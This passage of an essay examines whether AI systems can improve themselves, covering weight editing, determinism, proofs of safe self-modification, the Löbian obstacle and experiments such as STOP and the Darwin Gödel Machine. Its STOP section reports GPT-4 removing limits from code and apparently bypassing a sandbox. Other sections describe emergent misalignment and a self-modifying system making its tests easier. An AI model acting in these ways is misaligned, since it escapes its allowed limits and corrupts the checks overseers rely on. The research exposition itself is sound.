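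There is some evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. For *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as the second letter of the answer they would give, and trained other models to predict it from records of that behaviour. Meta's Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly about 32 per cent of the time. The advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks. A system can also predict its own behaviour without being able to improve it.

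### Writing to the weights

Changing a model's weight to an exact value is easy because the weight is a number in a file. It is harder to know which weights to change and to avoid affecting unrelated behavior.

The best-studied case is the editing of a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues treated one layer of a language model as a kind of look-up table. The input k stands for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the layer multiplies it by a table of weights W to give an output Wk, from which the model recalls that the tower is in Paris. To make it recall Rome, an editor needs the layer to give a different output v for the same input. The simplest change that does this is

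W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. But for any other input q, the layer's output also changes, by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

This is zero only if q and k do not overlap. If the overlap (the last fraction) is a tenth, a tenth of the change leaks into the other fact. Meng and colleagues used a refined version of the formula that protects common inputs. Their edited model placed the tower in Rome even when they worded the question differently. They could not protect everything, because a network's facts share the same weights.

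The side effects of edits add up. If each edit disturbs an unrelated fact by one per cent in a random direction, a hundred edits disturb it by about 10 per cent and 10,000 edits by about 100 per cent, because random errors grow with the square root of their number. When Akshat Gupta and colleagues edited models one fact after another in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), they found roughly this pattern at first, as the models slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities. After that, a single further edit could ruin the models.

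*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Wanli Yang and colleagues, found that even single edits work less well than researchers had believed. Methods with reported success rates of about 96 per cent succeeded only 38.5 per cent of the time on more realistic questions, partly because earlier tests had given the model pieces of the correct answer while it was answering. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods failed badly. Some better techniques keep working through more edits, including one that restricts each edit to changes that should leave a chosen set of stored facts intact.

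Self-improvement requires much more than this. Someone editing where a model places the Eiffel Tower knows what the new output should be, but nobody knows what output a given layer should produce to make a model a better scientist, so there is no v to put in the formula.

That is why most improvement comes from changing the training code, the data and the scaffold, which people and models can read. An engineer who wants a model to be better at mathematics collects problems with checkable answers, changes the training procedure and uses gradient descent to find the weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents that write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files, as part of building AI. Such an agent can read and edit the instructions for making its successor but has very little insight into the weights that will result.

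### What a model may touch

Access also depends on permission. A model offered to the public receives and returns text. It cannot open the file that holds its weights unless the scaffold gives it a tool to do so, and companies guard those files closely because anyone who copied them would have the product. The same weights also serve many users at once, so a change made in one conversation would affect everyone. Developers therefore normally keep the weights fixed between releases and let an agent write only to its notes and a limited set of folders.

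A company can give agents more access inside its own laboratory, where they may edit training code and start experiments. Models with public weights can have even more access, because anyone who downloads one can choose what to let it edit. So the second and fourth premises hold for some systems and not for others, often for reasons that aren't technical.

The tests that a self-modifying AI has to pass must stay outside the part of the system it can change. Otherwise it could raise its score by making the tests easier, and comparing scores would no longer separate good changes from bad ones. Sotala warns of a similar problem, wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to achieve its goals when it does not. His example is an emulated person who deals with the stress of friends dying by giving himself the delusion that they are alive, and who might then no longer want to correct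 it.

### Improving a system that nobody understands

It is possible to improve something without understanding it. Evolution did, and so did the engineers who trained today's language models. Sotala pointed out in 2012 that a digital mind could create thousands or millions of copies of itself, try a different modification on each, test them for a long time and delete those that turned out worse. This requires only the third premise, copying and restoring, which holds perfectly for neural networks. A company can save a model's weights every hour of a training run and go back to the last good version when something goes wrong. Nobody can do this for a human brain, and drugs and implants won't make it possible.

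But when an agent tries many edits, some useless ones will look good by chance. Suppose it tries 100 edits that make no difference and tests each version on a separate set of 100 bugs, and every version has a 60 per cent chance of fixing any given bug. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The best of 100 random draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top version will score about 72, and the agent will appear to have improved by 12 points when it hasn't improved at all. It can detect this by retesting that version on new bugs, as long as it has enough of them and they resemble the work that matters.

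A change can also have harmful effects that tests don't measure. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a set of selected questions unrelated to coding, the model then gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. A test of its coding alone would not have revealed this. Such a change is easy to revert once somebody notices the problem, but a self-improving system might build several more changes on top of it first.

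Confirming that a new training procedure works may also take a full training run. Researchers save time and compute by testing ideas on small models, but an idea that helps a small model doesn't always help a large one. Even so, a training run is far shorter than a human generation.

A good part of the read-write argument still holds, but not the part Yudkowsky emphasised. He imagined a mind that could trace its own thinking down to the code and redesign it. Current systems can read and rewrite their scaffolds in roughly this way, but their weights are about as opaque to them as neurons are to people. Their advantage over people is that somebody can copy them, experiment on the copies and discard the failures.

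Human engineers can read and change the same files as the AI, and they have made nearly all the progress so far by doing so. Read-write access is therefore strong evidence that AI systems are easier to improve than brains, but much weaker evidence that an AI will improve itself faster than people can improve it. To do that, the AI has to be better than the engineers at choosing what to try next, or quicker at trying it, because it gains little from the files being its own.

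## Deterministic hardware, and whether a self-modification can be proved safe

Testing a copy of an AI is more informative if repeating the test gives the same result. Computer hardware is deterministic, meaning it produces the same output whenever the program, input and starting state are the same. A neuron in a brain, by contrast, may respond to a signal once and not respond to the same signal a minute later.

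### Deterministic, reliable and predictable

A deterministic machine can still be wrong. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374, when the answer is 1.33382. It gave the same wrong answer every time, because five entries were missing from a table built into the chip. The Pentium was deterministic, but it was not reliable for these divisions because it didn't give the answers its designers intended.

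A procedure can also be reliable without being deterministic. One common test for whether a number is prime runs repeated trials, each using a randomly chosen number. A number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each trial, so its chance of passing twenty is below one in a trillion.

A deterministic program can still be unpredictable. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and stops at the first that isn't. Every step is deterministic, but nobody knows whether it would ever stop.

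The argument for self-improving AI uses determinism in two ways. First, if an edited program fails where the original succeeded, an engineer can restart both from the same saved state, reproduce the failure and be sure that the edit caused it. Second, if a chip always follows its specification, a mathematician can reason from a program's text about what it will do on every input, including untested ones. The second use also requires reliable hardware, because a theorem about the specification may not hold on a chip that departs from it.

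Such a proof can leave a great deal unpredicted. Nobody can tell from a chess program's code whether it will beat a particular champion, but someone might prove that it never makes an illegal move and always plays the move its search rated highest. A proof about an AI's goals would likewise have to concern what the AI tries to do, not what then happens in the world.

### Good's reliable parts and random synapses

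Good wrote in his 1965 monograph that reliable components would give a machine an advantage over the brain. Neurons are not fully reliable and don't all last a lifetime, so he reasoned that the brain must owe its efficiency partly to redundancy. A machine built from reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second, so he allowed that it might not have to be ultraparallel. It could also have perfect recall by recording all its experiences on film, with exact times.

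Yet Good left the strengthening of each artificial synapse to chance. He wrote that if every synapse changed with every use, their strengths would vary too quickly for the machine to be useful. Changing them every time would work only if a very small fraction of the machine were active at any moment, which would waste the rest. He also wanted to stop all the synapses from drifting up to their maximum strength.

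Random changes to single synapses can still add up to a dependable result. Suppose that a thought uses a million synapses and each has a one per cent chance of strengthening. On average 10,000 will strengthen, and about 95 per cent of the time the number will be within 200 of that. The machine learns nearly the same amount each time, although nobody can predict which synapses will change.

None of this requires random hardware. A computer can produce pseudorandom numbers, which look random but are the same every time the program starts from the same seed number. Good noted in passing that the probabilities in a deterministic machine would be of this sort. Engineers now use pseudorandom numbers in training neural networks, to set the initial weights and shuffle the training text.

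### Proving each rewrite correct

Yudkowsky used determinism more ambitiously in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, where he answered people who thought that nobody could make a self-modifying AI safe because it could delete any constraint from its own code. He replied that being able to change one's goals is no reason to do it. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) generalized the point, arguing that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions (the rules by which they score outcomes) from modification.

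But a system that wants to keep its goals might still lose them by mistake, and Yudkowsky looked to chip design for a way to prevent this. A manufacturer can't send out a correction for a finished chip as it can for a program, so engineers try to prove the design correct before the chip is made. They write a formal specification of what the chip should do and then prove that the circuit meets it. A person chooses the next intermediate result to aim for, a complicated program searches for a proof of it, and a simple program checks every line. The checker can be simple because each line must either be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Yudkowsky wrote that this makes a proof of ten billion steps just as reliable as a proof of ten steps.

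Proof-finding programs of the time couldn't do the whole job, because the number of possible next steps grows exponentially. Human mathematicians can find much harder proofs, but they make mistakes. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine the mathematicians' ability with a program's accuracy. It could invent a large redesign of itself, prove it correct, and only then adopt it, so that its goals might stay the same through many rewrites. He presented this as a possibility and did not work it out in detail.

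The combination of abilities looks less far-fetched now than it did then. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks each step.

Deciding what to prove is still very hard. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws that let one program work out another's secrets from how long certain operations took. The affected processors computed the right results. Their designers had specified what each instruction should produce but not what its timing might reveal, so even a correct proof that the chips met their specification would have missed the problem.

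For an AI, the specification would have to define what it means to have the same goals as before. Nobody can write that definition for a neural network, whose goals (if it has any) aren't stored in a labelled place. Proofs about networks have so far covered much narrower properties. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that some small aircraft collision-avoidance networks gave acceptable advice over whole ranges of positions and speeds. Each network had 300 units, and the proofs became much harder as the networks grew.

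### How small risks add up

Yudkowsky had good reason to ask for extreme reliability. Suppose that each change has a probability p of introducing a fault that nobody detects, and that the faults are independent. The chance that all n changes are sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each change has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsound, which would be an excellent record for a human programmer, the chance that 1,000 changes are all sound is about 37 per cent. If the risk per change is one in a million, that chance rises to 99.9 per cent, but it falls back to about 37 per cent after a million changes.

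Independence is a strong assumption, because one mistake in the checker could let through a fault in every later change, and a later version of the AI might find and repair an earlier fault. Some faults will be harmless. The formula therefore shows how demanding a long series of changes is, but does not estimate when an AI would lose its goals.

Deterministic hardware can't bring p down to zero, because a change can fail in two ways. The chip may miscalculate, or the change may be a bad idea that the chip carries out perfectly. If these have probabilities h and d, the chance that n changes all succeed is

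(1 − h)ⁿ × (1 − d)ⁿ

Engineers can make h as small as they like. They can run each calculation on two chips and repeat it if the answers differ. If each chip errs independently once in a million calculations, both will err on the same one only about once in a trillion, and the error will go undetected only if they produce the same wrong answer. This doesn't reduce d, because both chips carry out the same mistaken design. With d at 0.1 per cent, even perfect hardware leaves only a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 changes without a design error.

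Proof is meant to reduce d. It can remove failures to meet the specification, but not errors in the specification itself.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), which predates Yudkowsky's chapter, gives the most complete design for an AI that changes itself only when it has a proof that justifies the change. The program could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

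1. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world, which may be quite poor, and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. It also has a list of axioms. These describe the hardware, whatever its designers know about the environment, the costs and rewards of actions, the utility function, and the machine's own initial code.
3. The proof searcher runs many short programs, each of which writes out a proof and may propose a rewrite. It can extend a proof only by permitted steps, so an invalid proof can't arise.
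4. The searcher looks for a proof that making the proposed rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
5. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. Otherwise it keeps searching.

A program can contain a full description of itself, and programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own code.

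The fourth step compares switching to the new code with leaving the code alone. Leaving it alone includes letting the searcher continue, and the searcher might later find a better rewrite. So a proof that the machine should switch now is also a proof that it shouldn't wait for something better. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent. The proof also has to cover every later rewrite that the present one makes possible. The machine can change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one, which gives it the kind of goal stability that Yudkowsky wanted.

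The machine doesn't always have to calculate utilities. It could prove that making a subroutine twice as fast is worth the moment it takes to install the change, without knowing the utility of either version. If pressing a lever is the only way to earn a reward, it might prove that it should delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and just press the lever.

The drawback is that the initial searcher is slow. It gives each candidate program a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 10 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, its share is one part in 10²⁰. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need more than 3,000 years to give that program a single step. The machine may find a way to speed up its own search, but it must first find and prove that improvement with the slow searcher.

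The machine also has to skip every improvement it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time and memory will miss many provable ones too. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, people can't do much either. This is hard to accept, because engineers constantly improve software without proofs, and nearly all progress in neural networks has come from changes that people tried and found to work. For this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system named after Schmidhuber's, tests its changes instead of proving them useful.

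Schmidhuber also wrote that all physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic version of the machine would reason with probabilities about its own components as well as about the world. No theorem about the machine would then be certain, which weakens the assurance a proof can give, but only slightly if the errors are rare.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A self-improving AI faces another difficulty, which no amount of computing time would remove. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it builds a successor with the same goals, which builds another, and so on, like tiles across a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent that works by deduction would trust its successors by proving that whatever they conclude is true.

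Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would hardly need the successor. It knows only that the successor will first prove each action safe in T. So it needs to prove, in T, that any action provably safe in T is safe.

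The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is more than a formality. By his theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S. The proof starts with any statement S for which T proves this conditional. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then S". The next steps can be carried out inside T. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and together these give a proof of S, so S is true by the conditional. This establishes "if T proves L, then S", which is L itself. So T proves L, and therefore T proves S.

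S could be "this action is safe" or "0 = 1". If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove both sentences, and a proof in T would no longer be evidence that a sentence is true. The agent can therefore vouch for a successor's action only if it has already proved that action safe itself, in which case it didn't need the successor.

The agent can avoid this by building a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation could then prove less than the one before, even though the AI is supposed to grow more capable, and the series would eventually end.

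Schmidhuber's machine faces the same obstacle if it tries to justify a new proof searcher on the grounds that the new searcher will accept only proved rewrites. His theorem about optimal rewrites still holds, since it covers only rewrites that the machine proves useful. It doesn't guarantee that the machine can prove many rewrites useful.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered some technical ways for an agent to approve an endless series of successors without weakening its logic, but each had drawbacks. One danger is that an agent trusts its successors too much. Yudkowsky imagined an agent that has to press a button at some point. It proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself. Every successor reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

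Later researchers got further by giving up certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. In the long run it comes to trust its own later beliefs, roughly in the sense that if it learns it will later assign a statement a probability of 90 per cent, it assigns that probability now. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because this trust doesn't require the algorithm to be certain that it is always right. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the paper gives no bound on how long the trust takes to develop. The theory also covers only beliefs, not actions, so it doesn't show that an agent using the algorithm would keep its goals.

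Some work on action continues in Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned research notes and so a weak source. The notes consider an agent that can't fully predict its own later choices. In their derivation, an error in the prediction carries over to the result without growing. The agent can be confident that it will leave its own design alone only if those errors shrink towards zero as it learns.

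If the AI doesn't need to rewrite everything, a simpler approach is to keep the proof checker fixed and outside the AI's reach, and have the AI submit each change with a proof. People have their own reasons to trust the checker, so the AI doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, thought the obstacle was important for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but similarly preferred research that assumes a fixed top level and lets everything below it become very powerful. The AI can't improve the fixed part, but that seems a small limitation when the fixed part is a checker, which only has to apply a few rules correctly.

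The obstacle therefore blocks one demanding way to keep an AI's goals stable, which is for the AI to prove with certainty that it can trust an equally strong or stronger version of its own reasoning. It doesn't stop an AI from improving itself, and it doesn't apply to an AI that accepts changes because they pass tests.

### The same question, eighty different answers

Language models are not deterministic in ordinary use. After a model calculates the probability of each possible next token, the software usually picks one at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much randomness it uses. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

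The cause starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers that should sum to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

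The operations that a language model uses to produce text normally add their numbers in a fixed order. When researchers at Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical. They found that differences between runs don't come mainly from the parallel parts of a chip finishing their work in a different order each time, which engineers had commonly blamed.

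A server processes questions from many users together, in a batch. To keep the chip busy, it divides up the sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. If exactly the same requests arrived together again, the server would give exactly the same answers, so the hardware is deterministic even though a single user controls only part of the input.

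In its main experiment, Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. After that the texts could diverge further, because a model bases each new token on those it has already generated.

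The company then rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new version was slower. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, while the deterministic version took 55. Improving one component reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent longer than the standard software, though Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise its code. Within weeks, SGLang's developers, who make another program for running language models, reported an average slowdown of about a third.

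So this source of variation is a choice made for speed. Reproducing a result on a different chip model or with a new software version remains harder, since either may change the order of the sums. An agent also has to deal with changing web pages, programs that finish at different times, and tests like those in the first section, which sometimes fail when nothing is wrong.

### Chips that silently miscalculate

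Hardware also makes errors, and the worrying ones go undetected. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. One core made mistakes when encrypting data and matching mistakes when decrypting it. A test that did both on that core would have passed, but decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish.

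Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook described a similar case the same year. One processor repeatedly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software used such calculations to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and lost them. Rerunning a test on the same machine is a poor way to check for hardware faults, because a faulty processor can give the same wrong answer every time.

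In a 2023 study of more than a million processors at Alibaba, Shaobu Wang and colleagues found that about 3.6 in every 10,000 produced silent errors. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 processors has a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty processor. For an AI company, such errors are a routine nuisance. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six of them to silent errors, an average of one every nine days, not counting any that went unnoticed.

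Most hardware errors do not ruin training. A small error in one step is much like the random variation that gradient descent routinely handles, and after a large error engineers can restore a saved copy of the weights. A single wrong step can invalidate a proof, but engineers can have another machine check the whole proof with little extra computation. In both cases, hardware errors are a much smaller problem than mistaken designs.

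### Whether determinism matters when tests decide

AI companies accept a new model or scaffold because it does better on tests, and determinism might seem to make those tests much more precise. Suppose the bug-fixing agent works on the same 100 bugs twice, with no change to its scaffold, and random variation alters the outcome for 20 of them. The difference between its two scores then has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the agent could easily seem to have improved by 4 points. A deterministic agent would get the same score both times.

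But much of the variation comes back when an engineer compares the agent with a changed version. Adding a sentence to the model's instructions slightly changes the probability of every token that follows, and the answers about Feynman show that a tiny numerical difference can change the rest of a text. The new version may fix bug 37 and fail at bug 52 for reasons unrelated to whether the added sentence was good advice. Determinism guarantees that the edit caused these differences, but not that it would have similar effects on other bugs.

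The remedy is more testing. If the agent attempts each bug five times with each version, the standard error from random variation falls from 4.5 points to 2. This takes five times the compute, but it works even if the system isn't deterministic. Medical researchers handle variation between people the same way, by enrolling more patients, although adding a patient costs far more than running a program again.

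Training gives a similar result. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, and the training code adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers are. The code that generates the answers and the code that trains on them usually compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made the model's performance collapse partway through training. Making the two calculations identical prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

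Determinism is more useful for finding out what went wrong. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, engineers who have recorded its inputs can replay the run exactly, stop it just before the mistake and test fixes. Without determinism, the mistake may not recur for weeks.

Statistical tests are weakest against rare faults, which matter more when an agent rewrites itself many times because small risks add up. Suppose a change causes serious harm on one task in a million. A tester would need to run about three million tasks, all representative of the agent's real work, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harm even once. A proof could rule out the fault without running any of them. Testing is therefore good at showing that a change helps on average, but it takes a very large number of tasks to provide good evidence that the change never does harm. Determinism doesn't alter that, because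 repeating the same million tasks would only give the same million results.

Engineers can already prove properties of the ordinary code around a neural network. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. A program of that size could block an agent's access to its own tests and to files it has no permission to change. Proving the program correct would give engineers a guarantee about what the agent can access, but not about its goals. AI systems that write proofs may greatly reduce the work this takes.

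## Programs that have rewritten their own code

Several programs have rewritten parts of themselves and worked better afterwards. Most tried a change, measured the result and kept what worked. None first proved that its changes would help, which Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to do.

A program that scores higher after rewriting its own code may have become better at improving itself or only better at its task, and few researchers have measured the two separately.

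### A compiler that compiles itself

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate its own source code. Suppose they add an optimisation that makes translated programs run faster. They then build the new compiler in three steps.

1. The old compiler translates the new source code into compiler A. A applies the optimisation to other programs but doesn't benefit from it, because the old compiler produced A.
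2. A translates the same source code into compiler B, which does benefit and so runs faster than A.
3. B translates the source code once more, into compiler C.

C is identical to B. A and B come from the same source code, so they do the same calculations at different speeds, and a compiler's output normally depends on the calculations, not their speed. GCC, a widely used free compiler, builds itself this way, and the build reports an error if the second and third results differ.

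The compiler therefore speeds up once, then gets no faster until a programmer thinks of another optimisation. A compiler that searches for faster code until a time limit can make a smaller second gain, like the one in Yampolskiy's example, because it gets through more candidates once it is faster, but it still searches in the same way.

### EURISKO

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It started from concepts such as sets and used about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to create new concepts. It got as far as prime numbers and then produced less and less of interest. Lenat concluded that heuristics suited to sets didn't suit AM's later concepts, and that the program needed new heuristics.

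His next program, EURISKO, could create heuristics. It stored each one as a record with separate entries for its conditions, actions and past results, in the same format as the concepts it worked on. A heuristic could therefore modify other heuristics, or itself. For example, one found heuristics that usually failed but occasionally did very well, and made narrower versions of them. EURISKO also rated each heuristic's worth and updated the rating based on the heuristic's results.

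EURISKO's best-known success was winning a 1981 tournament of the game *Traveller*, in which players designed fleets of warships under a long rulebook. The program simulated battles between possible fleets overnight, and Lenat reviewed the results and removed the bad ideas. The winning fleet was mostly small, slow, heavily armed ships, which experienced players found absurd. EURISKO won again the next year under different rules. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

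The program invented some useful heuristics and then levelled off. Lenat and John Seely Brown published an explanation in 1984. AM's concepts were short Lisp programs, and a small change to a short mathematical program often produces another meaningful one. Heuristics are longer, so small changes to them usually produce nonsense. Splitting each heuristic into many short entries helped only for a while. Lenat decided that the program lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and he spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, an attempt to write that knowledge down by hand.

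Lenat didn't publish EURISKO's code, so other researchers couldn't rerun it to see how much of the improvement came from the program itself. No one measured whether its later heuristics were better at producing heuristics than the ones Lenat had written.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models remove much of the difficulty that Lenat and Brown described. They are trained on vast amounts of code, so the changes they suggest to a long program usually make sense. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used a language model to improve a program that improves programs.

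Such an improver, I, takes a scoring function u, a program s and a language model L. It returns a new program, which should score higher:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The researchers wrote the first improver, I₀, which asks the model for several better versions of s and returns the one with the highest score. Since an improver is also a program, it can work on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The improver was a program that improved other programs, and its score was the average score of the programs it produced. It could change its own code, but the language model it used, GPT-4, stayed fixed.

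In the main experiment, the improver worked on programs that solve a puzzle. Each program has to label new strings of ten 0s and 1s by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. It learns from labelled examples, but it isn't told which positions count, and some of the labels are wrong. With the first improver, the programs got about 61 per cent right, and the average rose over the next few rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 used various strategies when it rewrote the improver, such as keeping several good programs and developing each further. Some of these strategies resembled techniques that researchers published only after GPT-4's training data ended, though Zelikman and colleagues didn't think the results were better than what experts write by hand.

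They then gave one of the improved versions of the improver five new tasks, without letting it change itself again. It beat the first improver on all five. The average score rose from 21 to 75 per cent on one well-known logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on an assignment problem. This is good evidence that the later version was better at improving programs in general, but weaker evidence that it was better at improving itself, since, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, getting better at one doesn't necessarily mean getting better at the other. In some runs, performance fell from one round to the next.

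With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the improvers started at 65 per cent, slightly higher than with GPT-4, but their scores fell on average, and only 3 of 25 runs gained as much as 3 per cent. One kind of change made the improver replace text at random on a few lines of any program it worked on. This did little harm to the short puzzle programs but damaged the improver's own code, which was longer. The result fits Yudkowsky's view in 2002 that a program without much intelligence can't make itself intelligent.

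The researchers set the number of rounds in advance because each one took many calls to the model. GPT-4 sometimes removed limits that they had written into the improver's code. In 42 of 10,000 rewrites, it apparently bypassed a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untested programs. A written warning did not reduce the rate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a complete coding agent edit its own code. The first agent was deliberately simple and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The agent could rewrite its tools, instructions and way of working, all of which were Python code. It couldn't change the language models, the tests or the procedure that chose which agent to modify next.

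The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, including the poor ones. It chooses a parent from the archive at random, but not with equal chances. An agent that solves a fraction α of its test tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try it next. This prevents the search from spending all its time on the current highest-scoring agent.

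The parent then goes through one round of self-editing.

1. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a programmer would describe a missing feature.
2. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that change to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 test tasks, and more if it does well.
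4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The researchers ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with one part removed. The best agents solved these shares of the tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
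|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The improvements were sensible and fairly ordinary. The best agent could view part of a file and replace a few words without overwriting the rest, and it made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. The archive mattered a great deal. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a closely related agent, SICA, which edits its whole codebase. The version that imitates SICA by always modifying the best agent did clearly worse than the full system.

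Some of the Polyglot gain came from luck in selecting the best agent. On the full set of exercises, that agent solved 30.7 per cent and the starting agent solved 14.2 per cent, a gain of about 16 points rather than the 24 measured on the 50 tasks used for selection.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an article by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that took part in the work, concludes from the coding scores that the system "has also gotten better at improving itself". The reasoning is that editing an agent is a coding task, so a better coder should be a better self-editor. The third row of the table shows a test of this in which the unimproved starting agent made every edit. The score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the edits added 11 more. So a fixed agent making many changes, with a test to pick the good ones, produced nearly two thirds of the gain without recursion.

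The other 11 points are some evidence that later agents were better at making improvements. The share of new agents that could still edit code also suggests this: it was 51 per cent in the full system, compared with 33 per cent when the starting agent made every edit. But Zhang and colleagues report only one full run on SWE-bench. They repeated the Polyglot run three times and got similar scores each time, so that result is more reliable.

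The full system ran only once because the run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The comparison runs cost about $10,000 each, so the full system also had more than twice the budget. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and testing probably made up most of the total. The full system produced a new agent roughly every four hours, whereas a small edit and a quick test might take ten minutes.

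The improvements also helped other models, but unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, the figures were 23 and 33 per cent. The best Polyglot agent, which had developed with o3-mini, raised the scores of the two Claude models by just over one percentage point each, or about three exercises. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot exercises, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent improved less on SWE-bench, where it solved 24.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the starting agent.

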